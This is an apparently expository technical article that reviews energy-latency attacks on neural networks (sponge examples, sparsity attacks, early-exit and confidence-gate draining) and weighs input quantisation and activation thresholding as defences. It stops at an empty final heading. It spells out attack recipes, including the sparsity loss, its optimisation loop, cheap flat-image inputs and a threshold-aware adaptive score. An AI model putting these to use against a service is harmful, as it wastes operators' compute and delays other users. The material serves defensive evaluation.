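# Input quantisation and activation thresholding as defences against input-dependent cost attacks, and their limits

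## Why some inputs cost a neural network more than others

An input-dependent cost attack is an input crafted to raise the time, energy or computation that a neural network spends on it, whether or not the network's answer changes. It is a kind of denial-of-service attack, but the attacker doesn't need to send more requests than other users, because one ordinary-looking picture or sentence can use as many resources as several normal ones. The attack only makes sense against systems whose resource use varies with the content of the input. Many do, because engineers build in shortcuts that reduce the computation spent on easy inputs. Researchers have tried two defences that add little computation. Input quantisation rounds the input before it reaches the network, and activation thresholding sets small values inside the network to zero. Whether either can work depends on which shortcut the attacker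 targets.

### Zeros and the hardware that skips them

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights fixed during training, adds the products and passes one number, called its activation, to the next layer. In many image networks, the sum first goes through a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into exactly zero. For example, if a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 receives inputs of 2 and 3, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so it passes on 0. If the second input is 0.9 instead, the sum is 0.1, so it passes on 0.1.

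Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are exactly zero for a given input, and activation density is the share that are not. In the image classifiers that Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) tested in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, sparsity ranged from 48 to 74 per cent. They call it dynamic sparsity because the number and position of the zeros change with every input. Weights can also be zero, usually because the network was pruned, but they do not depend on the input, so an attacker who controls only the input cannot change them.

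Zero activations can save energy because multiplying a zero by a weight and adding the result to a running total changes nothing. Zero-skipping hardware detects the zeros and leaves out these operations, and some designs also compress the zeros out of the data sent to and from memory. Memory traffic matters a good deal to energy use. For their simulated chip in *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) assumed that fetching one 32-bit number from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules and multiplying it takes 3.7.

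The amount of computation in a run on such hardware therefore depends on the image, even when nobody has tampered with it. Krithivasan and colleagues put 500 images through a small classifier on a simulation of Cnvlutin, a zero-skipping accelerator. Sparsity varied by nearly 6 per cent from image to image and execution time by nearly 10 per cent. A sparsity attack alters an input so that fewer activations are zero, which pushes execution time towards the top of that range or beyond it. As the neuron above shows, a small change to an activation can be enough, because the processor does the same multiplication for an activation of 0.1 as for one of 100.

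*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the dense routines running on commodity GPUs generally multiply by scattered zeros instead of skipping them. On such a machine, a sparsity attack adds essentially no computation, and a defence that restores the zeros saves essentially none. The first thing to check about any deployment is therefore whether it skips zeros.

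By the same reasoning, an attacker who breaks a shortcut can add back at most the cost that the shortcut was saving. A model's headroom is the gap between its normal cost and its maximum cost.

### Stopping early and asking a bigger model

Some networks save computation with early exits, which are small classifiers attached to intermediate layers. If the top probability at an exit reaches a set threshold, the network stops there. Suppose the threshold is 0.9. A clear photograph of a panda gets a probability of 0.95 at the first exit, so the remaining layers don't run. A murky photograph gets 0.40 for panda and 0.35 for bear, so the computation continues to the next exit and possibly to the final layer. Instead of the top probability, some designs use entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers.

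Exits can save a lot of computation. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, fitted 14 exits to VGG-16, a standard image network, and found that it could correctly classify about half of a set of small test photographs with about half of its full computation. That figure overstates the practical savings because it assumes that the network stops at the first correct answer, and the correct answer isn't available when the network is in use. Practical thresholds trade some accuracy for speed.

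Fooling such a network does not necessarily slow it down. When Hong and colleagues ran attacks designed to cause wrong answers, the network often became faster as well as less accurate. Under one attack, the VGG-16 model's accuracy fell from 89 to 10 per cent while its efficacy rose from 0.77 to 0.85. (Efficacy is their score for how well a model uses its exits. It is near 1 if most inputs leave very early and 0 if none do.) The attack made the network confident in its wrong answers, so more inputs left early. To cause delay, the attacker has to flatten the probabilities at every exit so that no answer stands out.

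A confidence gate applies the same idea to two separate models, sending an input to the larger, slower one when the small one is unsure. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which the small model runs on a local device and takes 1.30 milliseconds, while the large one runs in the cloud and takes 27.4. The gate uses the margin between the small model's top two probabilities. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, an image scored 0.70 against 0.20 stays on the device, while one scored 0.45 against 0.40 goes to the cloud and takes about twenty times as much computing time.

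About 46 per cent of untampered images already go to the cloud, so an attacker who forces every image there multiplies the cloud's work per request by at most 2.17. Delays can grow by more than that, because other people's requests wait in the same queue and waiting times climb steeply as a server nears its capacity.

Neither attack needs special hardware, because extra layers and extra trips to the cloud add time on a GPU just as they do on other processors. This is one reason to distinguish these attacks from sparsity attacks when reading about defences.

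### Sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues made researchers take this threat seriously in June 2020, when they presented sponge examples, inputs that maximise energy use or latency. They found these inputs in two ways. The first was a genetic algorithm that starts with a pool of random inputs, measures the time or energy each takes to process, keeps the tenth that take the most, splices and mutates those, and repeats. An attacker using it only needs to be able to measure time or power. The second method, for images only, used the network's gradients to increase the size of the activations in all layers at once.

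Their headline result was that attack inputs often made language models use about 30 times the normal energy and time. The increase comes almost entirely from the number of tokens the model processes, rather than from zeros. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and common words are encoded in few of them. "Athazagoraphobia" takes 4 tokens, the same word with one typing error takes 7, and a string of the same length made of letters and slashes can take 16. A translation model also writes its output one token at a time, running again for each, until it produces an end marker. An attacker can therefore multiply the work several times by finding a short input with a long encoding and a very long translation.

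The measurements fit this explanation. At the smallest input size tested, the sponge examples raised one English-to-German translator's energy use about 31-fold on the simulated chip and its running time about 24-fold on a real GPU. At the same input size, a model that only had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical used 16 per cent more energy on the simulated chip. The team also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service from outside, using 50-character inputs and guided only by the response time, which they raised from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Some of the returned translations ran to thousands of characters.

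The same paper found very little effect on images. Vision systems usually crop or scale every picture to one size, so an attacker cannot lengthen the input and can raise energy use only by reducing the sparsity of the activations. On a simulated zero-skipping chip, the sponge images used 1 to 3 per cent more energy than natural photographs. The differences were too small to observe reliably on a GPU, though the team reported that the GPU's energy readings were statistically different.

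Attacks on the vision models added little energy partly because there was little saving to remove. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the simulated chip's handling of zeros cut the energy used on a natural photograph by about 13 per cent. Losing all of that saving would have added about 15 per cent, and the best attack added 3 per cent. DenseNet-161 saved more, so losing its whole saving would have added about 41 per cent, but the attack added only 2 per cent. Random images took less energy than photographs on every vision model, although random text took more energy than real text on the language models.

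Later work has also cast doubt on the vision result. Gu and colleagues report in their survey that the study behind SkipSponge, a later attack that alters a trained model directly, could not reproduce the original results and found an energy increase of at most about 3 per cent on the image classifiers tested. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) re-examined both of the original search methods and found simpler attacks of similar strength that needed a fraction of the computation, so the elaborate search may have added little.

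Papers on cost attacks often cite the 30-fold and 6,000-fold figures in their introductions. These figures are not evidence about attacks on sparsity, and a defence that restores zeros would not have protected the translator.

### What counts as cost

Papers in this field use at least four measures, and a defence can look good on one and poor on another.

- *Operations* are the multiplications and additions that the processor actually carries out.
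- *Latency* is the time from input to answer.
- *Energy* is what the run draws from the battery or the wall.
- *Energy-delay product* is energy multiplied by latency. If an attack raises both by 20 per cent, the product rises by 44 per cent, so figures in this unit always look more alarming.

The number of operations, the running time and the energy used do not rise in fixed proportion to one another. Gu and colleagues warn in their survey that moving data, starting GPU jobs or handling inputs in batches can determine the running time, in which case extra operations add less delay than their number suggests. In the sponge experiments on language, energy grew faster than time, by a factor of between 1.15 and 1.62.

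Real hardware is also noisy. Shumailov and colleagues saw energy and latency differ by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations. Many results on sparsity come from simulators because they avoid this noise, but their output is an estimate for a chip that the victim may not own.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute which small change to an input raises the cost. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, and papers differ on what the attacker can observe instead. In Krithivasan and colleagues' paper, the black-box attacker sees the predicted label and its confidence but can't measure sparsity, so must craft inputs on a substitute network, and these may not work on the target. In *Sponge Examples*, by Shumailov and colleagues, the black-box attacker can time the responses. The paper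 also considers a blind attacker, who can't query the target while crafting inputs and can only send ones that worked elsewhere. Those inputs still raised costs on other translation models roughly two- to threefold, compared with more than thirtyfold for the white-box attack.

Most of the published evidence concerns the strong attacker. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 19 attacks on running models, of which only three have a version that starts from a black-box setting. The survey also covers attackers who tamper with training so that the finished model uses more energy or time from the start. The discussion below leaves out these training attacks because input rounding and activation trimming were not designed to stop them.

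Attackers also differ in how much they may alter the input. A bounded perturbation keeps the change below a fixed limit so that a person would not notice it. In *GateDrain*, for instance, no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Other papers limit the total change across the image. An unbounded perturbation can be anything that is still a valid image. Krithivasan and colleagues argue that this is realistic where nobody looks at the camera feed, as in a self-driving car, provided that the network's answer stays the same. Unbounded attackers have many more inputs to choose from, so an attack's reported effect is hard to interpret without knowing its bound.

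### The two defences

Activation thresholding sets every activation below a chosen positive value to zero. Defenders hope that an attack on sparsity mostly turns zeros into small positive numbers, like the 0.1 in the earlier example, and that zeroing these won't change the network's answer. If so, the hardware can skip them again.

Input quantisation, also called bit-depth reduction, rounds input values to a small number of levels before they reach the model. The hope is that a bounded perturbation is small enough to disappear in the rounding. If the levels are multiples of 1/8, a brightness of 0.52 and a tampered brightness of 0.55 both become 0.5, so the attacker's change does not reach the network.

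Input quantisation and activation thresholding both need little computation. This is necessary because a defence against cost attacks is pointless if it uses more computation than the attack could have wasted.

Both defences are also more likely to work against an oblivious attack, which ignores the defence, than against an adaptive attack, which the attacker optimises against the defended model. An attacker who knows the rounding levels can aim for values on the far side of a boundary, and one who knows the threshold can aim above it. Rounding removes the usable gradient, but attackers have standard ways to substitute one. When Krithivasan and colleagues tested thresholding and quantisation against their own attack, they assumed that the attacker does not adapt.

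## How much an attack on activation sparsity can cost

A defence that restores zeros can remove at most the extra computation that the attack causes when undefended. Most of the evidence on the size of that increase comes from the sparsity attack of Krithivasan and colleagues.

### How the attack alters an image

The attacker starts from an ordinary image and looks for a similar one that gets the same label but leaves fewer activations at zero. The natural method is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a score, then adjusts the pixels to improve that score. The number of non-zero activations is a poor score because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't alter it, which gives no direction for adjusting the pixels.

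Krithivasan and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation, tanh(β·a), where a is the activation and β sets how steeply the curve rises. For one network they used β = 20, which gives 0 for an activation of 0, 0.20 for 0.01, 0.96 for 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for 1. The attacker therefore gains very little by raising an activation above about 0.1. This suits the attack because a small activation takes the processor as much work as a large one and disturbs the network's answer less.

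The full score, which the attacker minimises, is

L(x) = −(1/k) · Σ W · tanh(β·a) + c · (label loss)

The sum runs over all the activations, and k is the number of neurons. W weights each layer by its share of the running time or energy on the target hardware, so an extra non-zero value in a slow layer counts for more. The label loss is the usual cross-entropy, which grows as the network becomes less confident in the label it assigned to the original image. The attacker uses that label, whether or not it is correct, because they only want the output to look unchanged.

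The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to keeping the label unchanged. With c at zero, the attack on a small digit classifier cut sparsity 1.85-fold but reduced classification performance by 70 per cent. With c at 0.3, it cut sparsity 1.83-fold and accuracy didn't fall. Keeping the label therefore barely weakens the attack, and an operator who monitors only accuracy would see no sign of it.

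Each round of the search has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the score and add 0.9 times the direction accumulated in earlier rounds (this is momentum, which keeps the search from zigzagging).
2. Move the image a fixed small distance against that direction.
3. Clip the result, so that every pixel stays in the valid range and the total change stays within the limit.

In the bounded experiments, the altered image could differ from the original by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.8 or 0.9, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.9 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph changes each value by about 4 steps on the 255-step scale. After 75 or 100 rounds, an outer loop can adjust c, raising it if the label changed and lowering it if not. One pass with c = 0.5 was good enough, and extra passes improved the result by only 2 to 3 per cent.

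### When the attacker can't see inside the network

A black-box attacker can't measure sparsity, so has to craft the image on a substitute network. Images crafted on one CIFAR-10 classifier also reduced sparsity in three others, by only 10 to 12 per cent less than a direct attack on each would have. However, the other networks often misclassified these images, and accuracy fell by nearly 60 per cent.

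The black-box version has two stages. The attacker first crafts the image on the substitute with c set to zero, ignoring the label. If the real network gives the image the wrong label, the attacker corrects the image with ZOO, an existing attack that estimates gradients by repeatedly querying the network with slightly different inputs. This correction takes no account of sparsity, but it changed sparsity by no more than 2 per cent. With unbounded perturbations, the two stages together reduced sparsity 1.43- to 1.67-fold and raised running time 1.24- to 1.5-fold. These effects are close to those of the white-box attack, but achieving them takes a great many queries.

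### What it did to four networks

Krithivasan and colleagues attacked one network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), two trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and VGG-16 trained on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They estimated the attack's effect on two hardware designs. They wrote a cycle-by-cycle simulator for the first, the Cnvlutin accelerator, from its published description. The second, SparCE, extends a general-purpose processor so that it can skip instructions when a value is zero, and its designers supplied the simulator.

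The white-box results on Cnvlutin were as follows, with the average over the four networks in brackets.

| Factor of change | Bounded perturbation | Unbounded perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in sparsity | 1.16–1.52 (1.25) | 1.55–1.82 (1.70) |
| Rise in latency | 1.12–1.43 (1.19) | 1.37–1.59 (1.48) |
| Rise in energy-delay product | 1.18–1.67 (1.32) | 1.51–1.99 (1.79) |

Energy alone, estimated roughly by dividing the energy-delay product by the latency, rose about 11 per cent under the bounded attack and 21 per cent under the unbounded one. The effect on SparCE was much smaller. Latency rose by a factor of 1.04 to 1.14, and the energy-delay product by a factor of 1.08 to 1.30.

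The paper illustrates the effect with a self-driving car that has about 600 milliseconds to notice an obstacle. The attack raises Cnvlutin's time per frame from about 20 to about 29 milliseconds, so it can run VGG-16 on only 21 frames in that time instead of nearly 30. But each attack image took 20 minutes to craft on a single graphics card, so an attacker with similar equipment would have to prepare the images in advance and could not alter a live camera feed frame by frame.

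Sizing the hardware for the clean image that needs the most computation wouldn't be enough here. The least sparse attacked image in each test set had 1.58 to 1.78 times less sparsity than the least sparse clean one.

### The headroom calculation

On ideal zero-skipping hardware, the number of multiplications in a layer is proportional to its activation density. Equivalently, *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) states that ideal throughput equals the throughput without skipping divided by the density. At sparsity s, an attack that removed every zero would multiply the work by 1/(1 − s).

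A layer with 60 per cent zeros has a density of 40 per cent, so the worst possible attack, which removes every zero, makes it do 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as many multiplications. If the attack instead reduces sparsity 1.7-fold, the unbounded average, sparsity falls to 60/1.7 = 35.3 per cent, density rises to 64.7 per cent, and the layer does 64.7/40 = 1.62 times as many multiplications.

The same fall in sparsity adds more work to a layer that had more zeros to begin with:

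| Zeros before the attack | Ceiling on extra work | Sparsity falls 1.25-fold | Sparsity falls 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0× | 1.20× | 1.41× |
| 60% | 2.5× | 1.30× | 1.62× |
| 70% | 3.3× | 1.47× | 1.96× |

An attack that reduces sparsity by a factor r, though, uses up a share 1 − 1/r of the headroom, whatever the starting sparsity. The share is 20 per cent for the bounded average and 41 per cent for the unbounded one. It is better than the raw multiple for comparing attacks, because it separates the strength of the attack from the network's original sparsity. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list a score of the same form, which another team devised for attacks on networks that discard parts of an image.

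For networks with roughly 50 to 70 per cent zeros, Krithivasan and colleagues give 2 to 3 as a "trivial limit" on the reduction in sparsity. That is about right as a limit on the growth in density, but a ratio of two sparsities has no upper limit, since the second can fall to zero. If their 1.7 is really the growth in density, the layer in the example ends at 68 per cent density instead of 64.7, which is a small difference. The difference is larger for a layer with 50 per cent zeros, where the extra work is 70 per cent instead of 41.

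### Why latency rises less than the multiplications

The first layer of an image network works on the pixels themselves. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs contain almost no pixels that are exactly zero, so skipping zeros saves little time in that layer, and an attacker can barely slow it by removing them. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the first layer took 26 per cent of the total time. If the other layers did 1.62 times as much work, the whole run would take 0.26 + 0.74 × 1.62 = 1.46 times as long. MNIST images are about 80 per cent zeros, so an attacker can slow the first layer of the MNIST network too.

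Parallel hardware loses more of the saving because some units wait for others to finish. Cnvlutin feeds its multipliers through 16 lanes, and *Cnvlutin2* (2017), which describes a successor design, explains that every lane waits for the one with the most non-zero activations before the next batch begins. If the busiest lane has 14 non-zero values and the others have 8, the batch takes 14 steps. An attack that raises the others to 12 makes them do 50% more multiplications, but the batch still takes 14 steps.

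Krithivasan and colleagues attribute the weak result on SparCE to the time a general-purpose processor also spends on loop counters and on working out memory addresses. *SparCE* (2017) supports this explanation. It simulated layers with sparsity from 10 to 90 per cent and reports a speed-up of at most 1.96-fold, although skipping would ideally make a layer ten times as fast at 90 per cent sparsity. Over whole applications, skipping cut running time by 19 to 31 per cent. An attack that removed all of that saving would make the applications take 1.23 to 1.45 times as long, so the effect on SparCE was small because skipping saved little time in the first place.

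*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* notes that specialised GPU routines can exploit scattered zeros to some extent, but that irregular memory access often makes the real speed-up much lower than the ideal. So 1/(1 − s) is an upper bound on how much an attack can increase the number of multiplications, and a loose upper bound on how much it can increase running time. Where the hardware allows it, an operator can get a better estimate of the slowdown by timing the same model with zero-skipping on and off.

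### Flat images need no search

An attacker who doesn't care about the label has a much easier option, which is to use images with large areas of uniform colour. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Andreas Müller and Erwin Quiring found such areas both in the images that the original sponge searches produced and in the ImageNet photographs with the highest activation density. They traced the high density to three consecutive operations in most image classifiers.

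First, convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image. The response is large, either positive or negative, where the image contains the pattern the grid encodes, such as an edge. A flat area has no pattern, so its responses cluster near zero.

Batch normalisation then rescales the responses of each grid using figures fixed during training. It subtracts a recorded mean μ, divides by a recorded spread, multiplies by γ and adds β (a different β from the one in the attack). Since these figures don't change when the network is in use, each grid has a fixed threshold:

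θ = μ − β · √(v + ε) / γ

where v is the recorded variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Responses above θ come out positive, so they survive ReLU, the third operation.

Müller and Quiring computed these thresholds for the first ten such sequences in several common networks and found them below zero more often than above. If the threshold is −0.2, a detailed photograph might give responses of −3, −1, 0.5 and 2, of which ReLU zeroes the first two. A flat image might give −0.1, −0.05, 0 and 0.1, and ReLU zeroes none of them. In a grid with a positive threshold, ReLU instead zeroes the whole flat image, but such grids are less common. Random noise gives widely scattered responses, which helps explain why random images took less energy than photographs in the original sponge experiments.

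This led to two cheap attacks. One runs a collection of ordinary photographs through a network and keeps the densest. The other makes nearly flat images by drawing every pixel from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 on the 255-step scale. Without that slight variation there would be only one image to send, and an operator could easily spot the repeats. For four of the seven networks tested, the percentages of activations that were non-zero after ReLU were:

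| Network | Random noise | Ordinary photographs | Genetic search | Densest photographs | Nearly flat images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.5 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.0 | 51.7 | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 46.7 | 43.7 | 46.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 56.4 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 68.4 |

The genetic search took 25 to 106 minutes per image. Selecting the 100 photographs with the densest activations from a set of 50,000 took less than 10 seconds per selected photograph, and the time to make a nearly flat image rounded to zero.

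On ResNet-18, the flat images raise density 1.20-fold, where the maximum is 1.69-fold. Müller and Quiring say it is hard to go further because the grids in a layer respond to different patterns, so no single image can suit them all, and because the input has less influence on deeper layers.

Flat inputs also occur without an attacker. Müller and Quiring mention underwater scenes and pictures with sky in the background. A photograph that produces dense activations on one network tends to do so on the others. If a camera system's computing load rises, it is worth checking what the camera is pointing at before suspecting an attack. Where such scenes are the normal workload, brief retraining may help modestly. After Müller and Quiring briefly retrained ResNet-18 on 2,510 flat-looking photographs, its sparsity on similar ones rose by 4.5 per cent on average. Retraining on the same number of randomly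 chosen photographs produced no gain.

### Re-runs and newer measurements

The 2020 results have not held up well in the one direct comparison. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues ran the sparsity attack, the sponge searches and the flat images against ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The sparsity attack raised estimated energy by 0.1 to 0.8 per cent. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, for example, density rose from 58.8 to 59.3 per cent and energy from 50.57 to 50.68 millijoules. The flat images raised energy more on ResNet-18, by 2 to 3 per cent, but on MobileNet-V2 one set raised it by half a per cent and the other used slightly less energy than normal photographs.

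Low headroom explains part of this, since zero-skipping saved ResNet-18 only about 13 per cent of its energy, as in the original sponge experiments. It can't explain the rest, because density itself barely changed. The attack also failed to preserve the labels, which it had done best in 2020. Accuracy fell from 94 to 80 per cent on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, and from 94 to 21 per cent on MobileNet-V2. The survey lists no public code for the attack, so the reimplementation may have been weak, or these networks may differ from the older ones. Either way, the rises of 1.5-fold and more come from a single team's simulations on four networks, and would need testing on a different model before anyone relied on them there.

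Energy readings from running systems are scarce, and they don't establish how much energy an attack on sparsity can add. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) attacked models that recognise a wearer's movements, but took its energy figures from CodeCarbon, a software package, rather than from a meter on a zero-skipping chip. Gu and colleagues put the overhead at about fourfold and discuss the study together with attacks on training. Lost zeros alone could cause a fourfold rise only if the hardware had been saving three quarters of the energy before the attack.

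The largest recent increases come from spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses instead of numbers and do almost no work when no pulse arrives. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, altered recordings from event cameras and audio sensors so that the networks performed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many operations, while at least 98 per cent of the predictions stayed the same. Such recordings are extremely sparse, so an attacker has much more room to add activity than in a photograph. A single fixed alteration, computed in about a minute and applied to every input, increased the number of operations only 1.09- to 1.24-fold. The energy figures are again estimates, obtained by multiplying the number of operations by 23.6 picojoules, the published energy use of one operation on Intel's Loihi chip. They leave out the power that the chip draws whether or not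 any pulses arrive.

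## Setting small activations to zero

Activation thresholding adds one comparison to the work of each neuron. With a threshold t, a neuron whose activation is a passes on

T(a) = a if a ≥ t, and 0 if a < t

With a threshold of t = 0.2, activations of 0.05, 0.19 and 0.7 become 0, 0 and 0.7. ReLU already compares each value with zero, so using a higher threshold adds almost no work. The processor still has to compute each activation before comparing it with t, but the next layer can save work by skipping multiplications by the new zeros.

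As a defence, this works only if the attack's new values lie below t and the values that the network needs lie above it.

### The 2020 test

The main evidence on this defence comes from Krithivasan and colleagues, who tried it against their own attack. They gave each layer a separate threshold and set it in three steps:

1. Run attacked images through the network and record the layer's mean activation.
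2. Use that mean as the first threshold.
3. Raise or lower the threshold until sparsity increases and the loss of accuracy on untampered images is tolerable.

A starting threshold equal to the mean activation can remove most of a layer's non-zero values. For example, a layer with activations of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.85 has a mean of 0.2, so this threshold sets two of its three non-zero values to zero.

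The team reports four settings, which allowed clean accuracy to fall by up to 0, 1, 2 and 5 per cent. The settings that lost no accuracy had a negligible effect on the attack. At the 5 per cent setting, thresholding reduced the attack's effect on sparsity by only 6 to 8 per cent across the networks. Elsewhere the paper gives a slightly smaller loss of accuracy, 4 per cent, for an 8 per cent reduction. The two statements may describe the same result, since the second covers all the defences the team tried and the 5 per cent setting may have lost only 4 per cent.

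A 5 per cent loss is large for these networks. If the figure is in percentage points, the error rate of the better CIFAR-10 classifier would rise from 9.1 to 14.1 per cent, and the digit classifier, which normally gets 0.55 per cent of its images wrong, would make about ten times as many mistakes.

The paper doesn't specify what the 8 per cent is a percentage of, but the recovery is modest on either plausible reading. In the headroom calculation, the average unbounded attack raises the number of multiplications 1.62-fold in a layer with 60 per cent zeros. If thresholding restores 8 per cent of the lost zeros, the increase is 1.57-fold. If it raises the attacked image's sparsity by 8 percentage points, the increase is 1.42-fold.

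The test favoured the defender because the attacker did not adapt to the thresholds and the defender tuned them on images produced by the attack. An operator can obtain such images by running the published attack on their own network, but can't know whether a real attacker will use the same method. The paper also doesn't mention a separate set of attacked images for the final test. If the team tuned and tested on the same images, the thresholds may do worse on new ones.

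The test also favoured the attacker by using unbounded perturbations. A bounded attack can change the image less and may create smaller activations, which a low threshold could set to zero. Krithivasan and colleagues don't report thresholding results for the bounded attack, so thresholding could work better against it.

### Why the threshold doesn't catch the new activations

The result is puzzling because the same paper shows that the attack's new activations are small. Krithivasan and colleagues plotted the values in the first convolutional layer of one CIFAR-10 network just before ReLU. Under attack, the negative values rose and many became positive, but they stayed close to zero. The team says this helps preserve the network's answer.

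The attack's score encourages small values because, as explained earlier, its tanh curve gives almost no extra reward for activations above about 0.1.

The paper doesn't explain why thresholding misses these values. The most likely reason is that untampered images also produce many small positive activations and the network relies on them. A threshold depends only on size, so it can't distinguish small activations that the attack created from those that help the network classify the image.

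A hypothetical example shows how this limits the defence. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a clean image produces 400 non-zero activations, and an attack raises the number to 647 without changing the original 400. The operator then sets a threshold that removes 60 per cent of the 247 new activations and 25 per cent of the original ones. The attacked image now has 399 non-zero activations, and the clean image has 300.

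With the defence, the attacked image therefore takes as much computation as a clean image did without it. But the defence also reduces the computation for clean images, so the attacked image still takes 1.33 times as much as a clean one. On the clean image, the network loses a quarter of its non-zero activations. These were the smallest, so they made up less than a quarter of the total signal, but the network did not learn to work without them.

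If the threshold removes a share p of the new activations and a share q of the original ones, the ratio of attacked to clean cost falls from R to

R′ = 1 + (R − 1) · (1 − p) / (1 − q)

The table applies this formula to the invented layer, where R is 1.62.

| New activations removed | Original activations removed | Left in attacked image | Left in clean image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 647 | 400 | 1.62 |
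| 25% | 25% | 485 | 300 | 1.62 |
| 60% | 25% | 399 | 300 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 10% | 385 | 360 | 1.07 |
| 10% | 25% | 522 | 300 | 1.74 |

In the second row, the threshold removes the same share of both groups. The attacked image needs 162 fewer operations, but deleting a quarter of all activations at random would achieve the same. The operator has only reduced the network's computation and accuracy. A useful test of thresholding must therefore measure the computation used on both clean and attacked images with the defence switched on.

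Whether the absolute number of operations or the ratio matters more depends on how the operator uses the operations saved. A device with a battery sized for 400 operations per layer is fully protected in the third row of the table, because the attacked image needs only 399. If the operator instead uses the saved operations to serve more customers on the same chip, the system is now sized for 300 operations per image, and an attack again overloads it by a third.

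The poor result may have other causes. The plot of small values covers only one layer of one network, and the new activations in deeper layers may be larger. Errors can also build up across layers, because removing small activations in one layer changes the sums in the next, where more activations are then removed. A threshold that is harmless in a single layer may therefore be too high when applied in every layer.

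An operator can test whether thresholding might help their own model by recording, for each layer, which activations are non-zero on a clean image and which appear only in its attacked version. They can then calculate what share of each group falls below each possible threshold. If the two shares rise together as the threshold increases, no threshold will help in that layer. If most of the new activations disappear well before the original ones do, thresholding is worth trying.

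Thresholding may work better against the nearly flat images described earlier, which need no search. In that example, all four of the flat image's responses survived ReLU. If batch normalisation leaves the scale unchanged, they become activations of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3, and a threshold of 0.35 would remove them all. The detailed photograph's two non-zero activations, 0.7 and 2.2, would both survive.

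A flat image gives nearly the same small activation everywhere, so a threshold just above that value removes nearly all the activations. However, ordinary photographs also contain flat areas such as sky and walls, and the network's accuracy may depend on activations from those areas. The published evidence doesn't establish how much accuracy would be lost. Measuring the loss would take little work, and it would be useful because flat images are the easiest attack to carry out.

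### An attacker who aims above the threshold

An attacker who knows the thresholds has no reason to create activations that the defence will remove. The original attack needs only a small change, which is to count the activations above t instead of those above zero. A suitable score is

E(x) = Σ W · 1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − t)))

where a is the activation before thresholding, t is its layer's threshold and W is the layer's weight, as before. The fraction is a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1 with its midpoint at t. As in the original attack, the attacker raises this count while a second term keeps the label unchanged. The attacker also runs the search on the network with its thresholds in place, because they alter what later layers receive.

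In their original attack, Krithivasan and colleagues tried a sigmoid with its midpoint at zero. It worked less well than tanh, which reduced sparsity by a further 8 per cent on average. A sigmoid centred on zero gives an activation of exactly zero half the maximum score, so it approximates the count of non-zero activations poorly at that point. Moving the midpoint to t fixes this if the curve is steep enough.

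Suppose that t is 0.1 and the attacker sets β to 50. The two scores then reward activations as follows, with β = 20 for the original:

| Activation | Original score | Threshold-aware score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With the original score, the attacker gets most of the reward for an activation of 0.05, even though the defence then sets it to zero. With the new score, the attacker gets almost nothing for 0.05, so it has a strong incentive to raise the value to 0.15.

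No test of a threshold-aware sparsity attack appears to have been published. Gu and colleagues list none in their survey's discussion of activation sparsity, which repeats the 2020 finding that the sparsity attack withstands thresholding. The claim that a threshold-aware attack would probably succeed is therefore an inference.

The threshold makes the attacker's task harder because larger activations disturb the later layers more, which makes the label more likely to change. An attacker who can change the input only by a limited amount may also reach that limit before pushing enough activations above the threshold. But the attacker may be able to tolerate some extra disturbance, since having to preserve the label barely weakened the original attack on the digit classifier.

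If the attack succeeds, the operator could face a larger relative increase in computation than without the defence. In the last row of the earlier table, the threshold removes a quarter of the original activations but only a tenth of those added by the attack. The attacked image then takes 522 operations, down from 647 without the defence, but this is 1.74 times as many as a clean image takes with the defence in place.

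Thresholding also raises the maximum possible relative increase in computation, because it reduces computation for ordinary inputs but not in the worst case. The invented layer can have at most 1,000 non-zero activations. Without the defence, a clean image has 400, so an attack can increase computation at most 2.5-fold. With the defence, a clean image has 300, and the limit is 3.3-fold. An operator who plans capacity around the lower average therefore takes on more risk.

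### Spiking networks as a natural test

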